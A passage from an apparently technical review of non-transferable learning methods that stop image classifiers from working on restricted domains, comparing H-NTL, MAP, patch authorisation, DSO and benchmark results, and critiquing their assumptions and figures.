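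They compared this with the original source-only method, using its released code. Each cell gives percent accuracy on the source domain, then on the restricted domain.

| Source, restricted | Ordinary | Original, generated images | H-NTL, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-M, MNIST | 94.3 / 97.5 | 89.7 / 22.9 | 92.1 / 13.4 |
| SYN-D, MNIST | 98.2 / 55.3 | 96.3 / 14.4 | 95.2 / 10.5 |
| CIFAR10, STL10 (32×32 pixels) | 81.1 / 61.6 | 83.1 / 63.5 | 76.3 / 52.7 |
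| CIFAR10, STL10 (64×64) | 86.6 / 67.6 | 84.7 / 47.2 | 86.6 / 9.8 |
| VisDA synthetic, real (64×64) | 93.4 / 35.6 | 91.9 / 18.4 | 94.9 / 7.8 |
| Office-Home products, clip art (64×64) | 75.6 / 31.6 | 71.2 / 27.0 | 71.6 / 16.0 |

H-NTL had lower accuracy on the restricted domain in every row. The original method did much better on SYN-D and MNIST here than in its own paper, so its scores clearly depend on the run. The comparison also changes both the training method and the substitute images, so we can't tell which of them helped. The survey by Hong and colleagues doesn't settle this, because its benchmark trains every method on real restricted images.

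The CIFAR10 rows suggest why edits sometimes work. One of the 15 edits adjusts sharpness, which also separates CIFAR10 from STL10 at 64×64 pixels, as described earlier. A model that has learned to fail on sharpened CIFAR10 images would probably fail on STL10 too. At 32×32 pixels the difference in sharpness mostly disappears, and H-NTL still classified 52.7% of the STL10 images correctly. This corresponds, in the earlier example, to a real domain that differs from the source only in something the synthetic images never varied.

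Hong and colleagues also varied the number of edits from 1 to 12. With three or fewer, the model stayed more accurate on the real restricted domain than it did with more edits, while source accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that so few edits cover too narrow a range of styles.

Adding more edits worsens a problem already seen with the isolation domain, where the model rejects slightly altered source images. Here the training directly teaches the model to fail on its owner's pictures once they are a little brighter, rotated or off-centre. Hong and colleagues measured source accuracy on unedited test images, so their results cannot reflect this loss. A wider range of edits is likely to make the model reject more unseen domains, but also more of the ordinary variation in authorised data.

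### Starting from a trained model alone

The data-free version of MAP is for owners who have neither source data nor restricted data. Peng and colleagues generate source-like images from the trained model, then pass them through a "diversity generator" that learns to shift their means and spreads. They freeze successive parts of this generator, as with the original GAN, to shift the images in different directions.

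Two losses train the generator. One reduces the mutual information between an image and its shifted version:

average over i of [log q(z′ᵢ | zᵢ) − average over j of log q(z′ⱼ | zᵢ)].

Here zᵢ is the feature vector of image i, z′ᵢ is that of its shifted version, and q is an approximate distribution that predicts z′ᵢ from zᵢ. If zᵢ predicts z′ᵢ no better than it predicts the features of other shifted images, the two terms are equal and the loss is zero. The other loss uses MMD to pull the shifted images of each class towards the originals of that class, so that a shifted 7, for example, is still a 7.

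The two losses partly conflict. If both feature vectors identify the class, each carries information about the other, so their mutual information can reach zero only if the class is lost. The generator therefore has to compromise between images too similar to the source and images that have lost their content.

The results are weak. Across 12 pairs of digit sets, restricted accuracy fell from 61.8% to 45.7% on average, and source accuracy fell by 5.4 points. The MNIST model's accuracy on MNIST-M fell from 67.5% to 14.7%, but the MNIST-M model still classified 94.8% of MNIST digits correctly, and the USPS model's accuracy on MNIST fell only from 89.4% to 83.8%. The SVHN model lost more accuracy on its own domain (15.2 points) than on the others (9.7 points). The source images were also synthetic and MAP can only delete weights, so poor substitutes for the restricted data may not be the only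 cause.

### Authorising images with a patch

Wang, Xu and colleagues also use the synthetic domains for patch authorisation, in which a model works only on source images that carry a faint red patch. The restricted domain combines the source images without the patch and the synthetic images with and without it.

Training on source images without the patch teaches the model to require the patch. Training on the patched neighbours teaches it that an image must also look like the source domain. Each table cell gives percent accuracy on images with the patch, then without it.

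| Tested on | Trained on MNIST | Trained on USPS | Trained on SVHN | Trained on MNIST-M | Trained on SYN-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5 / 11.6 | 8.2 / 10.3 | 10.1 / 9.7 | 42.7 / 9.5 | 9.7 / 10.2 |
| USPS | 14.2 / 14.3 | 98.9 / 6.6 | 9.7 / 8.3 | 8.2 / 8.3 | 6.7 / 6.7 |
| SVHN | 17.7 / 16.2 | 8.7 / 8.6 | 88.9 / 9.2 | 16.1 / 7.1 | 15.7 / 9.1 |
| MNIST-M | 15.1 / 10.7 | 9.5 / 9.2 | 12.9 / 12.3 | 90.6 / 25.6 | 19.2 / 11.5 |
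| SYN-D | 7.7 / 9.3 | 10.4 / 10.3 | 11.8 / 11.5 | 32.2 / 22.8 | 95.8 / 33.7 |

The worst case is the MNIST-M model, which scored 42.7% on MNIST images with the patch and 9.5% on the same images without it. Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that 42.7% is low enough to discourage users. But the increase shows that the patch alone unlocks part of this model's ability on another domain.

The SYN-D model still classified 33.7% of bare SYN-D images correctly, although its training had included bare SYN-D images as restricted data. The SYN-D and MNIST-M models had the highest accuracy on bare images from their own datasets, perhaps because the patch is harder to detect against the busy backgrounds that only these two sets have.

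The same weakness appears with photographs. A model authorised for patched CIFAR10 images scored 13.5% on unpatched STL10 images and 42.3% on patched ones. *Model Barrier* reports a similar 42.5% on patched STL10 for its own method. Its scores on authorised data need caution, because they include 99.1% on patched SVHN, where its ordinary model reached about 91% without the patch. The patch carries no information about the class, so this gain may mean that the test included training images. H-NTL did better, with 87.4% on patched CIFAR10 and 9.7% on patched STL10. Its worst score on digits was 29.5%, for the SYN-D model on patched USPS.

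None of these results resolves the earlier objection that an attacker could copy the patch. Copying it would be easy, since it follows one fixed pattern and every authorised user has images that contain it. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that later work combine their method with cryptography.

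## How does distributionally robust optimisation restrict unseen domains?

Synthetic images cover only the kinds of change that the owner's generator or editing tools produce. Wang, Chi and colleagues object to the generative method of Wang, Xu and colleagues for this reason and because the owner has to retrain the generator whenever the authorised data changes.

Domain-specified optimisation (DSO) trains on source images alone. It adapts distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a technique for making models more reliable on unfamiliar data. In the paper that proposed it, DSO lowered accuracy on restricted domains more than the generative method did, but usually left it far above chance. The theory behind DSO does not explain why the model fails on new domains.

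### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can do well overall and badly on a small group, such as people with minority accents in speech recognition (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018, *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*). Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead minimises the loss on the worst distribution in an uncertainty set, which contains every distribution within a fixed statistical distance of the training data. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on ordering stock when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

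Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of recordings wrong for a majority accent and 25% for a minority accent, which makes up a tenth of the data. Its average error is 7%. If the minority's share rose to 30%, the error would be 11%. DRO prepares the model for such a shift by giving the minority's recordings more weight. The weights depend only on the losses, so the recordings don't need accent labels.

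DSO measures distance by the chi-square divergence. If each of n samples has a weight wᵢ and the weights sum to 1, the divergence from equal weights is

D = average of ½ (n·wᵢ − 1)².

Equal weights give D = 0. In the speech example, the minority's recordings count three times as much as before and the others 0.78 times as much, so D is about 0.22. The uncertainty set contains every weighting whose D is at most a chosen limit.

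### From true labels to error labels

DSO keeps the ordinary loss on source images and adds a worst-case loss with deliberately wrong labels. The error label is the true class number plus one, and the last class wraps round to the first, so a 7 becomes an 8 and a 9 becomes a 0. The objective is to minimise

source loss + K × (largest error-label loss over the uncertainty set).

The worst case in ordinary DRO is the weighting on which the model is most wrong, but in DSO it is the weighting on which the model gives the error labels the least probability. Lowering the loss on that weighting should make the model give wrong answers across the whole set.

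But the source domain is the centre of the set, and the model has to stay accurate there. Wang, Chi and colleagues therefore exclude the source distribution from the set. The conflict remains, because a classifier handles one image at a time, without information about how common that image is. Suppose the source domain consists of two equally common images and the model gets both right. It still gets both right if the proportions change to 60 to 40. No classifier can be right on all the source images and wrong on a reweighting of them, so the method can only compromise between the two losses.

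### A worked example

In this example, four source images have error-label losses of 4, 4, 1 and 1, meaning the model gives the error label a probability of about 2% on the first two and 37% on the other two. The budget is 0.5.

| Weighting | Weights on the four images | Divergence | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0 | 2.5 |
| Part of the way | ⅜, ⅜, ⅛, ⅛ | 0.125 | 3.25 |
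| Worst case | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 4 |

In the last row, n·wᵢ is 2, 2, 0 and 0. Each value differs from 1 by 1, so every term is ½ and the divergence is 0.5, which uses up the budget. The weighted loss rises from 2.5 to 4.

Duchi and Namkoong derive a formula that gives the same answer without a search over weightings. For a budget ρ, the worst-case loss is the smallest value, over all thresholds η, of

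η + √(1 + 2ρ) × √(average of (lossᵢ − η)²),

where any loss below η counts as zero excess. With η = 1 this is 1 + 1.414 × 2.121, or 4.

The heaviest weights go to the images that the model classifies correctly with the most confidence, because the model usually gives the error label the least probability on those images. Ordinary DRO instead gives the most weight to images that the model classifies poorly.

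The procedure also creates no new images because, as Kuhn and colleagues explain, a chi-square set built around a finite dataset contains only reweightings of the existing data points. For an owner with MNIST, the set includes versions with more weight on 1s or on slanted digits, but no digits on coloured backgrounds, so MNIST-M lies outside it at any budget. Sets based on the Wasserstein distance can include new images, but Wang, Chi and colleagues reject them as too hard to compute.

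*Appendix of Domain Specified Optimization* gives a different training algorithm, which computes the weights from the losses on the true labels and applies them to the error-label losses. In the example, if all the remaining probability goes to the true class, the true-label losses are 0.02, 0.02, 0.46 and 0.46. The weights would go to the third and fourth images, and the weighted error-label loss would be 1, the lowest possible value instead of the highest. Only the main paper's version matches the theory.

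### How much the weighting matters

Even the version in the main paper may gain little from its weights. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that this kind of DRO tends to produce the same classifier as ordinary training in classification tasks. A classifier with error rate e has a worst-case error rate of e + √(2ρe(1 − e)) under a chi-square budget ρ, up to a maximum of 1. With a budget of 0.125, an error rate of 10% becomes 25%, and one of 5% becomes 16%. The classifier with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, so minimising either one selects the same classifier.

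The same reasoning applies to the share of images that don't receive their error label, which suggests that the worst-case term in DSO does roughly what plain training on error labels would do. The proof doesn't cover the sum of that term and the source loss, so this is only a reason to doubt that the term adds much. A run with equal weights would test this, but Wang, Chi and colleagues don't report one.

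DSO's choice of budget gives a further reason. DSO finds the weights with a fast search method from *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences* (Namkoong and Duchi, 2016), which sets the budget to ρ/n for n samples. It also keeps their value of ρ = 50, which they chose "somewhat arbitrarily" for 723,969 training documents. With that many documents, the budget is 0.00007 and a typical weight can differ from the average by only about 1%. DSO uses batches of 32 images, so its budget is 1.56, enough to put all the weight on about eight images.

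The same ρ therefore defines a narrow set in one case and a very wide one in the other. Wang, Chi and colleagues varied ρ from 50 to 300 on three pairs of domains and found that it had little effect on accuracy. At 300, nearly all the weight can go to one or two images in a batch. If such different weightings give similar results, the choice of weighting probably contributes little.

### The batch loss and the scaling function

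Each training step draws two batches of source images, one for each loss. For a batch of n images, the loss is

L = Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ) + K(D) × max over w of Σ wᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ + 1),

where ℓ is the usual −log p for the given label and D is the divergence of the worst-case weights from equal weights. The scaling function is

K(t) = t if t ≤ 0.2, and K(t) = 1 otherwise.

The method uses K instead of removing the source distribution from the set, because removing it would make the optimisation problem non-convex and hard to solve. If the worst-case weights are nearly equal, they describe the source domain, so K shrinks the error-label loss towards zero. For the weights ⅜, ⅜, ⅛ and ⅛ above, K is 0.125. For the worst-case weights, D is 0.5 and K is 1. The cap at 1 stops the error-label loss from outweighing the source loss.

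K should almost never change anything, because the worst case normally uses the whole budget, as in the example. At the default settings that budget is 1.56, far above the 0.2 threshold. The appendix reverses the function, with K = 1 up to 0.2 and K = t above it, which would multiply the error-label loss by 1.56, or by twice that if the code leaves out the factor of ½ in the divergence.

### Why source accuracy can survive

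Both losses use source images, but they push the model towards different answers. The source loss dominates because the first sum gives every image a weight of 1, while all the weights in the second sum add up to only 1.

Suppose the model gives an image's true class the probability p and its error class the remaining 1 − p. If the image has weight w in the second sum, its total loss is

−log p − w log(1 − p),

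which is lowest at p = 1/(1 + w). The true class therefore keeps the higher probability whenever w is below 1. The first two images in the example have w = ½, so the best p is two thirds. In a batch of 32 with the default budget, no single image can have a weight above 0.34, which gives a p of at least 75%. If the weights even out over training, w is 1/32 and p is 97%.

This depends on weights that sum to 1. Many statements of DRO, including *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026), use weights that average 1 instead. The two losses would then have equal total weight, and the best model would give the true class and the error class 50% probability each. The appendix's algorithm divides both sums by the batch size, which keeps the 32-to-1 ratio, and the high source accuracy in the experiments is consistent with this.

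The loss explains why the model still works on the source domain but not why it fails elsewhere, since training uses only source-domain images. One possible reason is that training gives the error class the second-highest score. On unfamiliar images the model is less confident in the true class, so the error class might then score highest. Wang, Chi and colleagues don't test this explanation.

### What the theory assumes

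The theory makes three assumptions about the restricted data. The first, which is standard in the field, is that the images change but the probability of each label given an image does not. This is reasonable for most image datasets. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) makes the same point about nearly all the datasets in DomainBed, its test suite for models on new domains. The recommendation system for adults is again an exception.

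The second assumption is that distant domains need no treatment because a model trained on the source domain already does badly on them. This doesn't always hold. An ordinary model trained on MNIST-M does well on MNIST, even though the two sets have no images in common and the divergence between them is therefore infinite.

The third assumption comes from Lemma 5.3, which is meant to extend the failure from the uncertainty set to domains outside it. Let P be a distribution in the set and Q a restricted domain outside it, and let M be the largest possible loss. For the chi-square case, the lemma states that

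error-label loss on Q ≤ 2 × √(D × M × error-label loss on P),

where D is the divergence of Q from P. A low error-label loss on P would then guarantee a low one on Q, so the model would give wrong answers there too. The lemma requires that P and Q have the same support, which means that any image that can occur in one can also occur in the other.

Photographs and drawings don't meet this condition, because a pencil sketch will practically never appear in a collection of photographs. The divergence is therefore infinite, and the lemma gives no limit. The closest case in the experiments is probably Office-31, which has webcam and digital SLR pictures of the same kinds of object. Even there, sharpness and noise differ so much that few pictures from one camera could have come from the other.

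The condition also works against the method's purpose. If the restricted domain contains the same images as the source, the model gives them the same answers, so the two accuracies can differ widely only if the restricted domain consists mostly of images that are rare in the source. For example, if 5% of the owner's pictures were taken at night, a model that failed on all of them would lose 5 points of source accuracy and fail on 95% of a domain that is 95% night pictures.

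The inequality also has a mistake. If P and Q are nearly identical, D is close to zero and so is the printed limit, however large the loss on P, because the formula leaves out a term. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* gives the average squared weight as 1 + 2D, so the limit should be √((1 + 2D) × M × loss on P).

The corrected limit is too loose to help. P consists of source images, which the model is supposed to classify correctly. If it gives the error label a probability of 3% on them, as calculated above, its error-label loss is 3.5. With M = 10 and D = 1, the limit for Q is 10.2, which is above the largest possible loss.

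Wang, Chi and colleagues also prove that the gap between the loss on the training sample and the loss on the full source distribution shrinks as the sample grows, roughly as one over the square root of the sample size in the chi-square case. This result concerns how reliably training minimises the objective and does not cover how the model behaves on images from other domains.

### Results without restricted data

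The experiments cover digits, CIFAR10 and STL10, VisDA, Office-31, PACS and VLCS. The last two are new to this comparison. PACS has four artistic styles, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. The experiments use VGG-11 for digits and ResNet-50 for the rest, and each score is an average over five runs. Each cell in the table shows the fall in accuracy compared with an ordinary model, in percentage points, first on the source domain and then averaged over the restricted domains. "Combined" means the owner trained on three domains and restricted the fourth.

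| Source domain | Generative method | DSO |
|---|---|---|
| Office-31, Amazon | 0.0 / 9.0 | 1.0 / 30.0 |
| Office-31, Webcam | 0.0 / 21.5 | 3.0 / 64.5 |
| Office-31, DSLR | 3.0 / 27.5 | 3.0 / 63.5 |
| MNIST | 0.0 / 15.5 | 1.0 / 19.5 |
| USPS | 3.0 / 22.0 | 2.0 / 25.0 |
| SVHN | 5.0 / 6.8 | 2.0 / 17.8 |
| SYN-D | 0.0 / 3.8 | 1.0 / 21.0 |
| MNIST-M | 1.0 / 35.7 | 3.0 / 35.0 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.0 / 6.0 | 3.0 / 12.0 |
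| STL10 | 0.0 / 11.0 | 1.0 / 25.0 |
| VisDA, real | 5.0 / 6.0 | 0.0 / 28.0 |
| VisDA, synthetic | 0.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 16.0 |
| PACS, combined | 0.0 / 11.8 | 0.0 / 25.8 |
| VLCS, combined | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.0 / 23.0 |

DSO reduced accuracy on restricted data more than the generative method did in every row except MNIST-M, and it never reduced source accuracy by more than 3 points. The largest effect was on the Webcam model, which lost 64.5 points on the other two Office-31 domains, compared with 21.5 under the generative method.

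Some of these numbers differ from the per-domain accuracies in the appendix. In the appendix, DSO lowered the Webcam model's accuracy from 64% to 20% on Amazon pictures and from 96% to 46% on DSLR pictures. The average fall is 47 points, compared with 4 for the generative method. For PACS, the appendix shows source accuracy falling by 3.5 points, while the main table shows no fall. The two methods rank the same either way, but the Office-31 figures in the main table look too large.

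Much of the accuracy also remains. Across the 20 pairs of digit sets, accuracy in the appendix averages 64% for ordinary models, 47% for the generative method and 40% for DSO, while chance is 10%. After DSO, a model trained on SYN-D still correctly classified 69% of USPS digits and 68% of MNIST digits.

The generative method does much worse here than in its designers' experiments, where it cut accuracy on the same digit sets to 13.3%. The two sets of experiments used different amounts of training data, and the ordinary models in the newer ones transferred better, so there was more accuracy to remove. But the gap is large enough that DSO's lead may be partly due to a poor run of the generative method.

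### The case study of 16 tasks

Wang, Chi and colleagues argue that the average fall in accuracy is the wrong measure, because an owner needs protection only on domains where an ordinary model would work. For example, an ordinary model trained on VOC2007, one of the VLCS collections, scores 91% on Caltech101 and 51% on LabelMe, so only Caltech101 needs restricting. They therefore select the 16 tasks in which an ordinary model scored at least 80% on the restricted domain. A method passes if it keeps accuracy above 95% on the source domain and lowers it below 70% on the restricted domain.

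By the paper's count, DSO passed 15 of the 16 tasks and the generative method passed 4. DSO's one failure was the PACS model trained on art, cartoons and sketches, which still recognised 72.1% of the photographs. Restricted accuracy over the 16 tasks averaged 87.9% for ordinary models, 74.8% for the generative method and 51.3% for DSO.

The count of 15 passing tasks doesn't apply the source criterion strictly. According to the appendix, source accuracy after DSO was only 94% in four of them. One of these was VisDA, where the ordinary model also scored 94%, so no method could reasonably have passed. Two more tasks, both from PACS, had 95% source accuracy after rounding. The other nine clearly meet both conditions.

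The 70% threshold is also generous. Three digit-recognition tasks passed with accuracy between 68% and 70%, and a model that reads 69.5% of digits correctly is far from useless. The best result was on USPS, where the MNIST-M model's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 19.1%, but the generative method lowered it to 13.4%.

### The datasets left out

The experiments follow the DomainBed suite but leave out Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet because, according to Wang, Chi and colleagues, ordinary models already generalise poorly on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured ordinary models' accuracy at 67.5%, 47.2% and 41.2% on these three datasets, against 85.7% on PACS and 77.4% on VLCS. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports almost the same accuracies for the three.

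This reason is weaker than it looks, because the experiments include much harder pairs of domains. An ordinary model trained on PACS sketches scored 22% on photographs, and one trained on VisDA's synthetic images scored 35% on real ones. Accuracy also has to be judged against the number of classes. DomainNet has 345 classes, according to *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024), so chance is about 0.3% and an accuracy of 41% is far above it.

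The 2026 figures on Office-Home, which has 65 classes, are about 76% for both product pictures and everyday photographs, good enough that an owner might well want to block the model. The omission matters because datasets with many classes have caused trouble for other methods, including CUPI-Domain, which collapsed on Office-Home.

### The variant for unlabelled restricted images

If the owner has restricted images without labels, Wang, Chi and colleagues replace the uncertainty set with those images. They call this variant target-dependent DSO (TDSO). The loss is

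L = Σ ℓ(source image, true label) + Σ ℓ(restricted image, error label).

There are no weights and no K. The true labels are unknown, so the error label is the model's own prediction plus one. A wrong prediction can make the error label correct, as when the model classifies a 7 as a 6 and the image gets the label 7. Only a small share of images should get correct error labels this way.

The appendix recomputes these labels at every step from the current model. If the model classifies a restricted image of a 7 correctly, its target is 8. Once training changes its answer to 8, the target becomes 9, and so on round the classes. The model can never keep matching the target, so the safest output gives every class about the same probability.

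The results fit this account. The MNIST-M model classified 96% of MNIST digits correctly before training, and with fixed error labels it should have ended near 0%, but it ended at 9%, close to chance. Across the 20 digit pairs, restricted accuracy averaged about 8%, and source accuracy stayed within about a point of ordinary training. On Office-31, restricted accuracy was between 3% and 9%. The main exceptions were a CIFAR10 model that kept 39% accuracy on STL10 and a PACS model that kept 37% on cartoons.

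Wang, Chi and colleagues also tested how many restricted images TDSO needs, with DSLR as the source domain and Webcam as the restricted one. On Webcam, random guessing scores about 3% and an ordinary model scores 96%.

| Share of the restricted images used | Source accuracy (%) | Restricted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.6 | 36.9 |
| 40% | 96.8 | 23.6 |
| 60% | 97.0 | 10.3 |
| 80% | 96.2 | 5.0 |
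| 100% | 98.2 | 4.8 |

The paper describes the performance as good at every size, but using a fifth of the restricted images left accuracy at 36.9%, only slightly below the 40.1% that DSO reached on this pair with none. The owner needed at least three fifths of the images to bring accuracy near chance.

If the test included the training images, the low scores partly reflect images the model had already seen, but that would not account for the whole effect. For example, if the model scored 5% on the training images at the 60% share, it must have scored about 18% on the remaining images to reach 10.3% overall, which is still far below 96%.

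### Undoing the error labels

A user can reverse DSO's error labels, as with any fixed shift of labels, even when the model fails only partly. If the model gets 40% right on a restricted domain and answers one class too high on the other 60%, subtracting one from every answer would raise accuracy to 60%. Wang, Chi and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong answers are one class too high, so the real gain could be much smaller.

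One reply is that users don't know the rule. This is weak protection, because a user with a handful of labelled images could compare the model's answers with the labels and spot the pattern. The other reply is that the owner can use random error labels, drawn with equal probability from all the wrong classes, so that no fixed subtraction recovers the answer. At most, a user could learn which class the model avoids, and only if it avoids the true class more than the others. Random labels don't help when there are two classes, because the only wrong class is the opposite of the right one.

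They tested random labels on Office-31 and VisDA and describe the results as promising for both kinds of label, but show them only as a chart. Random labels don't single out any wrong class as the model's second choice, so if they restrict the model about as well as the fixed rule does, a consistent second choice can't be the main reason DSO makes the model fail.

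## How do the methods compare, and what does each assume?

Published figures for these methods come from different networks, image sizes and test sets, so a 50-point drop in accuracy in one paper may mean less than a 40-point drop in another. It is easier to compare what each method requires of the owner. The table, which draws on the survey by Hong and colleagues, uses "features" for a loss on the feature extractor's output and "outputs" for a loss on the class probabilities.

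| Method | Restricted samples | Restricted labels | Same classes | Source data | Loss acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Features and outputs |
| Zeng and Lu's text method | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Features |
| CUTI-domain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Outputs |
| CUPI-Domain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Features and outputs |
| H-NTL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Outputs |
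| MAP | Yes | No | Yes | No | Outputs |
| DSO | No | No | Yes | Yes | Outputs |
| TDSO | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Outputs |
| SOPHON | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Outputs |
| ArchLock | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Outputs |
| NTP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Features and outputs |

The table differs from the survey in two places. Hong and colleagues list DSO as using unlabelled restricted data, which is true only of its variant TDSO. They also list CUPI-Domain as acting on outputs alone, although two of its losses act on features.

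The last three methods defend against users who train the model further. SOPHON simulates that training while the owner builds the model, and ArchLock searches for a network design that transfers badly. NTP moves the class averages of the restricted domain's features closer together and spreads out the features within each class. This targets class information directly, while the feature losses in the original method and in Zeng and Lu's only separate whole domains.

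Some methods depend more than others on the restricted data having the same classes as the data the model should work on. A loss that raises −log p for the true label of a restricted image needs that label to be one of the model's classes. Zeng and Lu's losses don't use the class of a restricted text, and TDSO uses only the model's own prediction. Both objectives would therefore allow restricted data with other classes, but the experiments don't test that case.

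An owner with no restricted samples can choose DSO or the source-only versions of the original method, CUTI-domain, CUPI-Domain, H-NTL and MAP, which all train on synthetic images.

### Five methods under one test

The survey includes a benchmark, NTLBench, which covers the five methods with public code: the original method, CUTI-domain, CUPI-Domain, H-NTL and SOPHON. It doesn't cover DSO, and DSO's own experiments left out Office-Home and DomainNet, the two datasets where the benchmarked methods did worst.

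Hong and colleagues trained a VGG-13 network on 64×64-pixel images for up to 50 epochs, with labelled samples from both domains. They paired each domain with the next one in its dataset's list, so the averages cover only some of the possible pairs. For each method they tried five settings around the original ones and kept the setting with the best overall score on validation data. That score is

(source accuracy + 100 − restricted accuracy) / 2.

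A model that guesses at random scores 50, whatever the number of classes, because its accuracies on the allowed and restricted domains cancel out. Choosing settings by this score requires labelled restricted data, so an owner without labels might do worse than the benchmark results.

The table covers seven of the nine datasets and leaves out SOPHON. Each cell gives percent accuracy on the source domain, then on the restricted domain. Rotated MNIST contains the same digits rotated by different angles, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras.

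| Dataset | Ordinary | Original | CUTI-domain | CUPI-Domain | H-NTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.7 / 56.0 | 95.6 / 12.2 | 97.0 / 9.5 | 96.7 / 8.8 | 97.5 / 9.6 |
| Rotated MNIST | 99.2 / 62.4 | 98.7 / 12.3 | 99.2 / 15.5 | 98.8 / 21.0 | 99.0 / 10.8 |
| CIFAR10 and STL10 | 88.2 / 65.7 | 83.9 / 9.9 | 85.1 / 10.7 | 86.0 / 11.3 | 87.2 / 9.9 |
| VisDA | 86.8 / 37.7 | 82.0 / 10.9 | 85.3 / 8.9 | 84.6 / 8.2 | 86.5 / 8.6 |
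| Terra Incognita | 93.6 / 14.9 | 90.0 / 8.8 | 87.9 / 0.8 | 82.4 / 1.3 | 88.4 / 14.6 |
| Office-Home | 66.4 / 36.9 | 64.8 / 32.4 | 56.7 / 17.8 | 11.6 / 2.3 | 51.1 / 17.0 |
| DomainNet | 45.6 / 9.9 | 7.6 / 1.4 | 14.0 / 2.0 | 0.8 / 0.3 | 33.3 / 2.1 |

The methods mostly work on the first four datasets, which have 10 to 12 classes. On CIFAR10 and STL10, restricted accuracy fell from 65.7% to between 9.9% and 11.3%, while source accuracy fell by one to four points. The overall score rose from 61 for ordinary training to between 87 and 89. H-NTL had the best or joint best score on all four datasets, but it led the next method by at most about 1.5 points.

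The two isolation-domain methods had some trouble with rotated MNIST, where CUPI-Domain left 21.0% accuracy on the restricted digits and CUTI-domain left 15.5%. Rotating a digit moves its strokes but hardly changes its texture or colour, so style statistics, which ignore position, may miss the difference between these domains.

SOPHON lagged well behind on these sets. On CIFAR10 and STL10, it scored 69.5% on the source domain and 24.8% on the restricted domain, and its restricted-domain accuracy on Rotated MNIST was still 38.8%. Hong and colleagues note that it needs an extremely high number of training epochs, so the 50-epoch limit may have hurt its results.

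On Office-Home and DomainNet, each method either barely lowered restricted accuracy or lost most of its source accuracy. On Office-Home, the original method kept 64.8% source accuracy but left restricted accuracy at 32.4%, only 4.5 points below an ordinary model. CUPI-Domain lowered restricted accuracy to 2.3%, but its source accuracy was only 11.6%. On DomainNet, the original method cut source accuracy from 45.6% to 7.6%, and CUPI-Domain cut it to 0.8%, close to the 0.3% expected from random guessing.

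On DomainNet, ordinary training has a better overall score (67.9) than H-NTL (65.6), CUTI-domain (56.0), the original method (53.1) or CUPI-Domain (50.3), so an owner who cared equally about accuracy on the permitted and restricted pictures would do better without any of these four methods. An ordinary model already got only 9.9% of the restricted pictures right, so a method could gain less than ten points on those and lose up to 45 on the permitted ones.

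Hong and colleagues rank CUTI-domain first on overall score averaged across nine datasets. H-NTL kept the most source accuracy, averaging 79.0% against 76.9% for CUTI-domain and 83.0% for ordinary training. Results varied by dataset. CUPI-Domain lost 13.4 points of source accuracy on average, about 11 of which came from Office-Home and DomainNet.

### Why many classes cause trouble

Hong and colleagues report the imbalance without explaining it. A likely cause is that the source task takes longer to learn when there are many classes. Early in training, the network represents a chair from the source domain and a chair from the restricted domain similarly, so the source loss pushes it towards the answer "chair" while the restricted loss pushes it away. The network gets past this stage quickly on digits, because ten digits are easy to learn. On DomainNet, with 345 classes, even ordinary training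 ends below 50% accuracy, so the restricted loss opposes the source loss for most of the run, and failing on all pictures may be the easiest way to fail on the restricted ones.

H-NTL's result on DomainNet fits this account. Its restricted loss stops changing the model once the model reaches the target. H-NTL kept 33.3% source accuracy, while the other three methods in the table kept 14% or less.

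A second cause is the small number of images per class. Office-Home has about 15,500 images across four domains and 65 classes, which leaves an average of fewer than 50 training images per class in each domain after the benchmark's split. H-NTL has to train its helper network on these before using that network to teach the final model, and it lost 15.2 points of source accuracy on Office-Home. A shortage of images can't be the main problem on DomainNet, which has hundreds of thousands.

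### Three accounts of the same experiment

Published reruns of the source-only version of the original method vary widely in their results. For a model trained on MNIST, Wang, Xu and colleagues report an average fall of 72.27% on other digit sets. *Model Barrier*, the paper that introduced CUTI-domain, reports 57.3 points for the same method, and Wang, Chi and colleagues, who designed DSO, report 15.5 points.

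The figures differ partly because the metrics differ. The first is a relative fall, measured against the ordinary model's accuracy, and the other two are in percentage points. The test sets also differ, because *Model Barrier* leaves out SYN-D. The table makes all three figures comparable, and its second row recomputes the original result without SYN-D.

| Source of the figures | Test sets | Ordinary accuracy | After source-only training | Fall in points | Relative fall |
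|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | 4 | 53.2 | 14.8 | 38.4 | 72% |
| The same, without SYN-D | 3 | 59.0 | 16.0 | 43.0 | 73% |
| *Model Barrier* | 3 | 68.0 | 10.7 | 57.3 | 84% |
| Wang, Chi and colleagues | 4 | 53.8 | 37.3 | 16.5 | 31% |

The original result and the *Model Barrier* rerun agree reasonably well. Their accuracy drops on the same three test sets differ by about 14 points. Nine of those points come from the ordinary model, which transferred better in the rerun and so had more accuracy to lose. The protected models ended near chance in both, at 16.0% in the original and 10.7% in the rerun.

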